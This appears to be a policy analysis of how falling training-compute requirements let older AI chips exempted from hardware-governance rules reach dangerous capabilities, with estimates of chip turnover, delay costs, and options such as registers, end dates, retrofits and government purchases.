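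Better training methods can weaken a chip owner's competitive position while making a given ability easier to reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of methods that need less computation. The access effect lets more people afford a model of a given ability, and the performance effect gives everyone a better model for the same money. In the paper's example, the largest investor reaches ability X first. Smaller investors reach it later, when the largest has already moved well beyond it. The smaller investors' chips are then good enough to obtain X, though of little use for taking the lead.

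### Falling behind the leaders

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A cluster of 150,000 H100s would have been the largest in late 2024, when the largest actual site had the equivalent of 100,000, until that site reached 200,000 in February 2025.

By late May 2026 the record was about 760,000, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million in July. In under two years, the cluster would have gone from being the largest to about a seventh of the largest one's size, even if none of its chips had failed. The largest site planned for the start of 2028 would be about 25 times as big as the cluster.

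### 150,000 chips for 96 days

The same cluster looks much more capable against a fixed target. The time it needs for a training run is:

- Time in seconds = C ÷ (N × P × U)

C is the number of operations in the run, N the number of chips, P the peak number of operations each chip performs per second, and U the share of that peak it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and 40% of the peak is realistic for a well-run cluster. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations:

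- 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (150,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

The cluster is only 1% of a stock of 15 million H100s, but the run is large even by recent standards. The biggest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and had been growing about fivefold a year.

| Operations in the run | 150,000 H100s | 150,000 A100s |
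|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2 days | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ | 19 days | 2 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 96 days | 10 months |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 16 months | 4 years |

At fivefold growth, the largest runs would go from the second row to the last in two years. The owner of this cluster would soon be unable to match the leaders but could still do everything in the first three rows.

The formula leaves out much of the difficulty. Somebody has to gather 150,000 chips that belong to many different companies. Renting them for 96 days at October 2026 prices would cost about $950 million, and their owners would probably want to know who the customer was. The chips would also need a fast network between them.

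Power is another obstacle. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's data centres had about 1.5 kilowatts of power capacity for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2024. At that rate the cluster needs about 225 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The electricity for the run would cost around $50 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

The cluster also needs skilled staff. If its chips caused interruptions as often as those that trained Meta's Llama 3, training would stop about every twenty minutes. The 96 days cover only one successful run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. A government or a large company could manage this, but a small group could not, at least with the training methods the example assumes.

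### Better methods make an old stock go further

Suppose the computation needed to reach a fixed ability falls by a factor of e each year. A chip that performs the same number of operations can then do e times as much of the job. If owners retire a share d of the exempted chips each year, the stock's effective capacity, meaning its capacity for that fixed job, is:

- Effective capacity after t years = S₀ × ((1 − d) × e)ᵗ

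If 10% of chips are retired each year and the computing power needed for a fixed job falls threefold each year, the stock's effective capacity multiplies by 2.7 each year (0.9 × 3). In the earlier example, 14.6 million of the 20 million exempted H100-equivalents were still in use at the end of 2028. They could do as much of that job as 394 million could have done at the end of 2025.

The 96-day run that took 150,000 H100s at the end of 2025 would take about 5,600 at the end of 2028. The exempted stock could have supplied 133 clusters large enough for that run at the end of 2025, and could supply about 2,600 three years later. Effective capacity would grow unless owners scrapped at least two thirds of their remaining chips every year.

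| Yearly fall in computation needed | Yearly growth in effective capacity, with 10% retirement | H100s needed for the 96-day run after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.35 times | 44,000 |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 19,000 |
| 3 times | 2.7 times | 5,600 |
| 10 times | 9 times | 150 |

None of this changes the legacy share, because new chips benefit from the same methods. A regulator who watched only the share would think the exemption was becoming less important, while more owners of exempted chips became able to train the model the rule was meant to prevent.

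### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from older research. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures from 2025: a guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about three.

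Newer estimates are mostly higher, but also very uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models that reached each of several ability levels with the least training computation up to that time. For each level, it fits a line through these models to estimate how fast the required computation fell. The estimated fall for 2023 to 2025 is 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how the lines are averaged. The post's forecast for the following year is 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

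Trends fitted to so few models can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the training computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

A more reliable comparison uses two models released years apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of two to five each year. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post in February 2026, guesses that the overall rate is about ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes later stages of training,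 for which there is little public data.

Some of these gains depend on a stronger model to learn from. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the original training computation. The owner of old chips can do this only if someone else has already built the stronger model and made it available, which is more likely for an ability that leading models have had for some time.

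### The acceleration of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026), reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. It uses log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, for which lower is better. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

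Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the AI evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This does not mean e has risen sevenfold. A company can lower its loss with better methods or more computation, and only better methods help someone whose stock of chips is fixed. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing capacity at almost the same time. If so, the steep part of the record is partly a one-off.

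Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the loss measurements don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. The improvement since early 2026 is probably real, but the loss figures alone don't show how much of it an owner of old chips could copy.

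Loss also leaves out the ability that models gain from reinforcement learning, an important stage after pretraining in which they practise tasks and learn from the results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss record in December, notes that loss does not depend on this second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

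Reinforcement learning may suit old chips better than pretraining does. Much of the work is running the model to produce many separate attempts at a task, which can be split among chips with slow connections. An owner could also start from someone else's published pretrained model.

### Gains that depend on scale

A small cluster may not get the full benefit of methods measured on large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10, so the total gain was under 100-fold.

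Much of the gap comes from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper's figures for large runs are also uncertain, because they are extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs of 10²³.

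For an exempted stock of chips, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability may therefore fall more slowly over time. Each improvement shrinks the training run required, and smaller runs gain less from methods that work best at scale.

How much less a fixed stock of chips gains from better methods depends on how researchers measured the original gain. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers how fast AI could improve if the supply of chips stayed fixed, as it would for an exempted stock. In its invented example, a company compares its 2026 methods with its 2025 methods and finds a threefold gain, but it also used three times as much computation in 2026. With computation held at the 2025 level, the gain is 2.5-fold. If 10% of the chips were retired each year, the stock's effective capacity would then multiply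 by 2.25 a year instead of 2.7.

Experiments with small models give a more cautious estimate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, about seven hours' work for one H100, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year.

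Anyone with old chips could use those methods and data. But the tests were fairly easy, and Patel and Han think larger models may benefit less from carefully selected data. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that efficiency at a fixed level of ability improves by a factor of two to ten each year. Even at the bottom of that range, an exempted stock's effective capacity would grow by 80% a year.

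### What holds old chips back

An old chip performs fewer operations per second than a new one, and it has other weaknesses. The table uses Nvidia's approximate specifications for common data-centre versions.

| | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, gigabytes | 32 | 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory speed, gigabytes a second | 900 | 2,000 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
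| Connection to nearby chips, gigabytes a second | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Smallest floating-point format | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| Trillion 16-bit operations a second | 125 | 310 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Energy per 16-bit operation, B200 = 1 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1 |

Memory size limits which models fit on a chip, and memory speed limits how fast they answer. To produce each token for a single user, a chip normally has to read all the parameters the model uses for that token. If those take up 70 gigabytes, an A100 can produce at most about 29 tokens a second and a B200 about 114. Slow memory matters less when a chip serves many users together, because it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them.

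Software has eased the memory limit considerably. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a model of 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to 35, so it fits on one A100, usually with a small loss of quality. FlashAttention reorganises part of the calculation to avoid writing large intermediate results to memory. Some of this software doesn't work on every old chip, though. FlashAttention's second version, for example, needs an A100 or newer.

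On an A100, small number formats save more memory than time. The chip can store 4-bit parameters but usually has to expand them before calculating. It can also multiply 8-bit whole numbers, which is often good enough for running a model but awkward for training one. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, a B200 is about seven times as fast as an A100. If a job can be done with 4-bit floating-point numbers, the B200 is about 29 times as fast as an A100 using 16-bit numbers.

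Interconnect speed matters when a model is too big for one chip. Older Nvidia servers typically link eight chips at high speed and connect to other servers over a much slower network, while the newer NVL72 system links 72 chips at high speed. A model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. It fits easily in one NVL72 but needs four servers of eight H100s, which must pass results over the slower network. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects companies to need still larger linked systems to offer their next generation of flagship models to all their users.

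Mixture-of-experts models, a popular way to save computation, use only some of their parameters for each token. They need fewer operations, but the whole model still has to be in memory. Old chips therefore have less arithmetic to do, but their memory and connections come under more strain. Patel and Han count mixture-of-experts and FlashAttention among the innovations whose main benefit was making larger amounts of computing capacity usable. Much of that benefit goes to people with the newest clusters.

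Software can't change the energy an old chip uses for each operation, though it can reduce the number of operations. Newer chips use less energy per operation, and the difference adds up over a whole fleet. OpenAI had about 2 kilowatts of data-centre capacity per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 at the end of 2025. An owner who keeps old chips needs a bigger building and power connection for the same work, and both are harder to hide.

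### Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one

Most of these limits are more serious for training. In a conventional training run, all the chips work on one model and wait for one another at every step, so slow connections or a few slow chips delay the rest. Training also needs more memory, because the chips must store information for updating each parameter. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model that can run on one A100 needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or at least fourteen A100s, to train.

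Researchers have got around some of this by having groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results, which greatly reduces the traffic between groups. But the method has worked mainly for training runs well below the frontier, and it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

Running a finished model is easier than training one because separate copies don't have to communicate. Engineers can also split one copy across chips by layer, which is how the DumpsterCluster ran a large model on V100s. Suppose a dangerous ability requires a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. Training the model might have taken 150,000 H100s, but one copy takes up 1,000 gigabytes and fits on sixteen, which rent for about $44 an hour in total.

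The exempted stock is therefore practically unlimited for any ability that one running copy of a model can provide. The obstacle to using such an ability is the lack of a trained model. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, or a thief copies them, owners of old chips can use the ability years before they could have trained such a model themselves.

Some harms need thousands of copies of a model, such as a fraud campaign that holds conversations with millions of people. Efficiency gains matter for these harms because they let the same chips run more copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, not counting hardware improvements. If 10% of the exempted stock were retired each year, the number of copies it could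 run would still grow by a factor of about 2.9 a year.

The estimate comes from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period. Tadepalli combines it with three estimates for training to get a central figure of 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Even 1.5 times a year would more than offset a 10% retirement rate.

### What defenders can do with newer chips

Defenders may be able to offset a fixed threat because they will have far more computing capacity. If total computing capacity grows 2.5 times a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will reach about 310 million by the end of 2028. The share held by a cluster of 150,000 H100s would fall from 0.75% to 0.05%.

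The best-equipped developers would also reach a dangerous ability first. If two developers have equally good methods and train for the same length of time, the larger one's head start is:

- Head start in years = ln(larger cluster ÷ smaller cluster) ÷ ln(e)

A cluster of 1.1 million H100-equivalents is 7.3 times as large as one of 150,000. Its owner's head start is 2.9 years if the computation needed halves each year, 1.8 years if it falls to a third each year, and about ten months if it falls to a tenth. Faster progress in methods therefore gives defenders less time, and they could have almost none if a model leaked.

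Software security is the most promising use of that time. A company with a strong model can search its own code for weaknesses and fix them before attackers have a model that can find them. More computing capacity lets it check more code, and no attacker can exploit a weakness once it is fixed, whatever chips they use. But the fixes help only if people install them. A hospital that can't interrupt its old equipment for an update may remain exposed long after a fix is available.

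Biological weapons are harder to offset. Ho's post describes the worry that novices will have enough computing capacity to train similar models soon after leading models can help them develop such weapons. Defenders could use their newer chips to detect an outbreak sooner or design a vaccine faster. But they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine, and an attacker might need to succeed only once.

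New chips aren't automatically used for defence either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing capacity probably used less than half of the capacity in operation. Much of the rest ran ordinary commercial tasks, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. That capacity offsets a threat only if its owners or a government pay to use it for defence.

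## What chip turnover means for rules that exempt existing chips

Most proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms rely on turnover to shrink the problem of old chips. Turnover here usually means that old chips become a small share of the world's computing capacity, which can happen while nearly all of them still work.

### What proposals expect of turnover

Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check a sample of chips for training runs that broke the rules. By then, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features this requires. Governments might be unable to refit those chips or even find them.

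Shavit suggested that the importance of existing chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long trend towards more transistors on each chip. Meanwhile, anyone who gathers enough unmonitored chips can train a model without inspectors detecting it. This problem has become much more serious since 2023, as the stock of chips has grown to tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

Gomes would accept gaps in coverage as long as a rule governs the new computing power entering the market. O'Gara and colleagues worry about the growing number of ungoverned chips. They consider mechanisms less promising if they require major changes to a chip's design, since such mechanisms could take several years to reach production.

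Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe a device that combines a small processor that checks what a chip is doing with an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. They estimate that makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading chip designs. The previous generation would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They note that slower growth in computing capacity would lengthen this.

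If owners retire 10% of old chips a year and total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the share formula implies that old chips provide 6% of capacity after 2.7 years and 2% after 3.9 years. If capacity grows only 1.5-fold a year, old chips provide 25% and 14% after the same periods. In both cases, about two thirds of the old chips are still in use after 3.9 years.

Assumptions about chip life also affect what a treaty might let its members buy. Selling a new member chipmaking equipment is probably riskier than selling it chips, because a country that later left the treaty could keep making chips in its own factories. If chips last only a few years, a country that had only bought chips would soon run out of useful ones. But chips could last a long time. If 2% failed each year, a country that left with a million chips would still have about 900,000 after five years.

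In *Part III* of the series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) address the objection that better methods let people do more with old chips. They accept that any given ability will need less computing power over time, but they expect whoever has the most computing power to stay ahead and to use the best models for defence. They therefore favour rules that follow the frontier over a fixed limit on what anyone can do. Such rules would not protect against an ability that defence can't keep up with.

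### What a delay adds to the exempted stock

A mandate can't start before the mechanism exists, and CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years. If S is today's stock, G its yearly growth factor and w the wait in years, then:

- Exempted stock = S × Gʷ

Under the earlier projection, the stock will be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The table shows how much a mandate would exempt if it started 18 months or four years later.

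| Yearly growth in total capacity | Exempted if it starts in 18 months | Exempted if it starts in 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 6 times today's stock (300 million) | 119 times (5.9 billion) |
| 2.5 times | 4 times (200 million) | 39 times (2.0 billion) |
| 1.5 times | 1.8 times (92 million) | 5 times (250 million) |

A stock of 5.9 billion H100-equivalents is not a realistic forecast. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts of power capacity per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. Even if future chips needed only a fifth of that, 5.9 billion would use more than a third of the electricity the world now generates. Growth will have to slow, but even if the stock grows only 1.5-fold a year, waiting four years makes the exempted stock five times as large.

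To see this cost in the exempted share, a regulator has to compare different start dates on one fixed day. The next table does so for the end of 2030, with 2.5-fold growth and 10% retirement a year:

| Mandate starts | Exempted H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2030 | Share of total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 33 million | 2% |
| Mid-2028 | 150 million | 8% |
| End of 2030 | 2.0 billion | 100% |

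Buyers could also rush to buy chips before the rule starts. If they brought forward six months of purchases, the stock exempted in mid-2028 would rise from about 200 million to 310 million. A shortage like the one in 2026 would limit this, because factories couldn't make the extra chips. In a glut, sellers would have good reason to encourage early buying.

Delay could also make a mandate harder to impose. A government now needs the cooperation of only a few companies, because they make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the mechanisms. Alibaba's shipments of its own AI chips show how a mandate on American designs could cover less of the market over time.

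A government could require hardware mechanisms in new chips now and decide later what they should report or limit. CNAS points out that such mechanisms can sit unused until someone needs them. Requiring them now would stop the stock of fully exempt chips from growing while governments debate the rules.

Regulation could also begin with weaker protection against tampering. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates for exported chips, then moving to hardware that reveals tampering, backed by occasional inspections, and later to hardware that resists tampering without inspections. A chip sold with weak protection is easier to govern later than one sold with none, provided its maker can still update it.

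*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article, estimates that a well-funded effort could make wide use of fully tamper-proof chips feasible 6 to 12 years from early 2026, and could add tamper-evident parts to existing chips in 3 to 8 years. It reports that work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees had stalled. Petrie and Aarne had wanted the device ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the rest of the decade.

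### When a rule slows or stops production

Dilution depends on factories making more chips. A government worried enough about AI to restrict old chips may also want to restrict production, which would remove most of the benefit of dilution.

Suppose a treaty stopped all production at the end of 2026, when the world had 50 million H100-equivalents. Every chip would then be exempt from a mandate that covered only new chips. If 2% failed each year, about 45 million would remain after five years and 41 million after ten. The ten-year figure is less certain, because nobody has published failure records for chips that old. Owners would have no new replacements to buy, so they would repair chips they might otherwise have scrapped.

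Halting production would leave the world with about 46 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, compared with about 2 billion if 2.5-fold growth continued. But better methods would still raise the surviving chips' effective capacity every year.

A limit on production would have a similar effect. If factories could add only 10 million H100-equivalents a year, all with the required mechanism, the old chips would still provide about 48% of total capacity after five years. With unrestricted 2.5-fold growth and the same 2% failure rate, they would provide about 1%.

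So a rule that halts or sharply limits production has to deal with existing chips directly from the start. Governments would have to register them, inspect the sites that hold them, and refit or buy any chips they didn't want to leave ungoverned. A halt would also make old chips scarce, so a government that planned to buy some should do so before announcing the halt.

### Who holds the existing chips

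Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government could begin a register of AI chips with these five companies. Registering 71% of American guns would require reaching tens of millions of people, many of whom have guns with no surviving sales record. Large numbers of AI chips are also hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling.

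Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registers. Export controls already require companies to keep some of the necessary records. The census would include even fairly weak chips, since registering them costs little and makes it easier to add controls later if they prove more dangerous than expected. Inspectors would visit sites at random to check that each registered owner still had the chips and had not built a large undeclared cluster.

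Public information is a poor substitute for such a census. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 Nvidia Hopper chips and 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, but Nvidia says it had shipped about 4 million Hopper chips by October 2025. Customs records can help fill the gaps, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database that combines them with production data to estimate where chips have gone. Customs records can show that a country has imported chips, but not which building the chips are in.

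The user of a chip often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Inspectors could use a register of owners to find chips, but they would need the cloud companies' customer records to learn who was training a model on them.

The 29% of capacity outside the five companies came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than three times what OpenAI was using. Even a very good census could miss a dangerous number of chips. A census that found 99% of today's 50 million would miss 500,000, more than three times as many as in the cluster in the earlier example of a 96-day training run, though the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to reduce the missing capacity to roughly the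 level of other minor sources, such as gaming chips. But they warn that a government could pressure companies to falsify their records and might hide data centres of its own.

Registration becomes harder to check once large companies sell their old chips to many small firms. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips in a few data centres and secretly sells 1% of them. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If a thousand small firms hold those chips instead, 100 each, the same check could mean visiting more than 250 sites, and a missing chip might reveal only one small firm's sale.

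The register therefore needs to record each sale. Shavit proposes a directory that links every chip's permanent identity number to its owner and is updated when a chip is resold or damaged. Inspectors would investigate any owner who reported losing many chips. The best time to set up such a directory is while the five companies still have most of the stock, since they can report each buyer as they sell.

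### Four ways to treat existing chips

A government can exempt old chips permanently, exempt them until a fixed date, require owners to refit them, or buy them. The cost and effect of each option depend on the age of the chips.

| Treatment | Cost as chips age | Effect as chips age |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Owners pay nothing, but any inspections continue while the chips work | Old chips fall further behind new ones but can still reach a fixed threshold |
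| Exemption to a fixed date | Falls, because an older chip has fewer earnings left to lose | Applies only to chips still in use on that date |
| Retrofit | Stays about the same per chip, so it rises relative to the chip's value | Falls, because the chip has fewer years of use left |
| Purchase | Usually falls with the resale price, though a shortage can raise it | Removes less computing capacity per chip but more per dollar |

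Permanently exempting existing chips makes most sense for a rule about the largest training runs, because old chips soon make up too small a share of the world's computing capacity to support the largest runs. It is riskier when a fixed number of chips is enough to cause harm.

**An end date** can cost owners little if it is several years away. The next table assumes that owners rent out their chips full time, that rents fall by 18% a year, and that owners would stop anyway once rent no longer covered running costs. It starts from October 2026 rents of $1.30 an hour for an A100 and $2.74 for an H100, with hourly running costs of $0.40 and $0.70.

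| Owners must stop using the chip after | Remaining earnings lost, A100 | Remaining earnings lost, H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 67% |
| 3 years | 19% | 25% |
| 5 years | 2% | 5% |

A five-year limit costs these owners little because their chips would be nearly worthless to them by then. It could still matter to a regulator because few of those chips would have broken, and without a limit many would go to buyers with cheaper power or a strong reason to avoid the rule.

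An end date for the exemption works only if officials can find the chips when that date arrives. Owners could sell their chips abroad beforehand, or they could lobby for an extension, as users of halon in aircraft have begun to do. A government could make evasion harder by registering chips when the exemption starts and exempting only registered chips.

Retrofitting should happen early, while a chip has many years of use ahead and the cost is small compared with its price. If parts and labour cost $1,000 per chip, that would be about 5% of the price of an H100, 17% of the price of an 80-gigabyte A100 and nearly 17 times the price of a V100, at the hardware prices Cao and colleagues used in March 2026. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would find a cost increase of more than 1% to 2% a significant burden in normal circumstances. They guess that the limit would be about 5% if regulations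 required the device and 20% if it had high-level backing.

Engineers could add a mechanism by putting a checking device in a spare slot in the server, or by replacing the network card or the small controller that manages the hardware. The network card is promising because the data that chips exchange during a large training run passes through it. But an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, so the chip would also need a sealed enclosure or regular inspections.

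A firmware update is cheaper and faster. On chips that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, an owner can't simply write a replacement. But Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access could get some devices to accept altered firmware by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the signature. The manufacturer also has to cooperate, and owners have to install the update. An exporter can install it before shipping a chip, which is one reason to start with exported chips.

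Retrofitting large data centres might take two to four years if all went well, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, compared with three to five years to replace their computing capacity. Retrofitting would therefore save little time, so it is most useful for chips that owners would otherwise keep much longer, or when new chips are unavailable.

**Purchase** is the only one of the four that removes a chip without depending on the owner's future behaviour, provided the government destroys the chip or keeps it secure. At March 2026 resale prices, 100,000 V100s would have cost about $6 million and 100,000 80-gigabyte A100s about $580 million. The V100 design was then nine years old and the A100 design six. An A100 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a V100, so buying the same computing capacity in V100s would cost about a fortieth as much.

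These are the prices of chips that owners had already decided to sell. An owner with steady customers would want more. On the rent assumptions above, an A100 would earn about $19,000 after running costs before it became unprofitable to run, so buying 100,000 from such owners could cost $1.9 billion. Buying the same number would cost about $1 billion at the June 2026 price of A100 servers in China, which was roughly $10,000 a chip. A purchase that large would probably raise prices in the small used market.

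Chips don't always become cheaper for a government that waits to buy them. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) reported that H100s cost more to rent than they had several years earlier.

Buying every existing chip is unrealistic, because the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $370 billion at $18,500 each. A government could instead require large owners to offer it their old chips before selling them to anyone else. It would then buy far fewer chips, at roughly the market price, just before they became much harder to track. The owners could spend the money on new chips, so the purchases would reduce ungoverned capacity only if those new chips had the required mechanism.

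A low resale price weakens the argument that old chips are worth too little for an exemption to do harm. People who want to avoid the rule can buy those chips cheaply.
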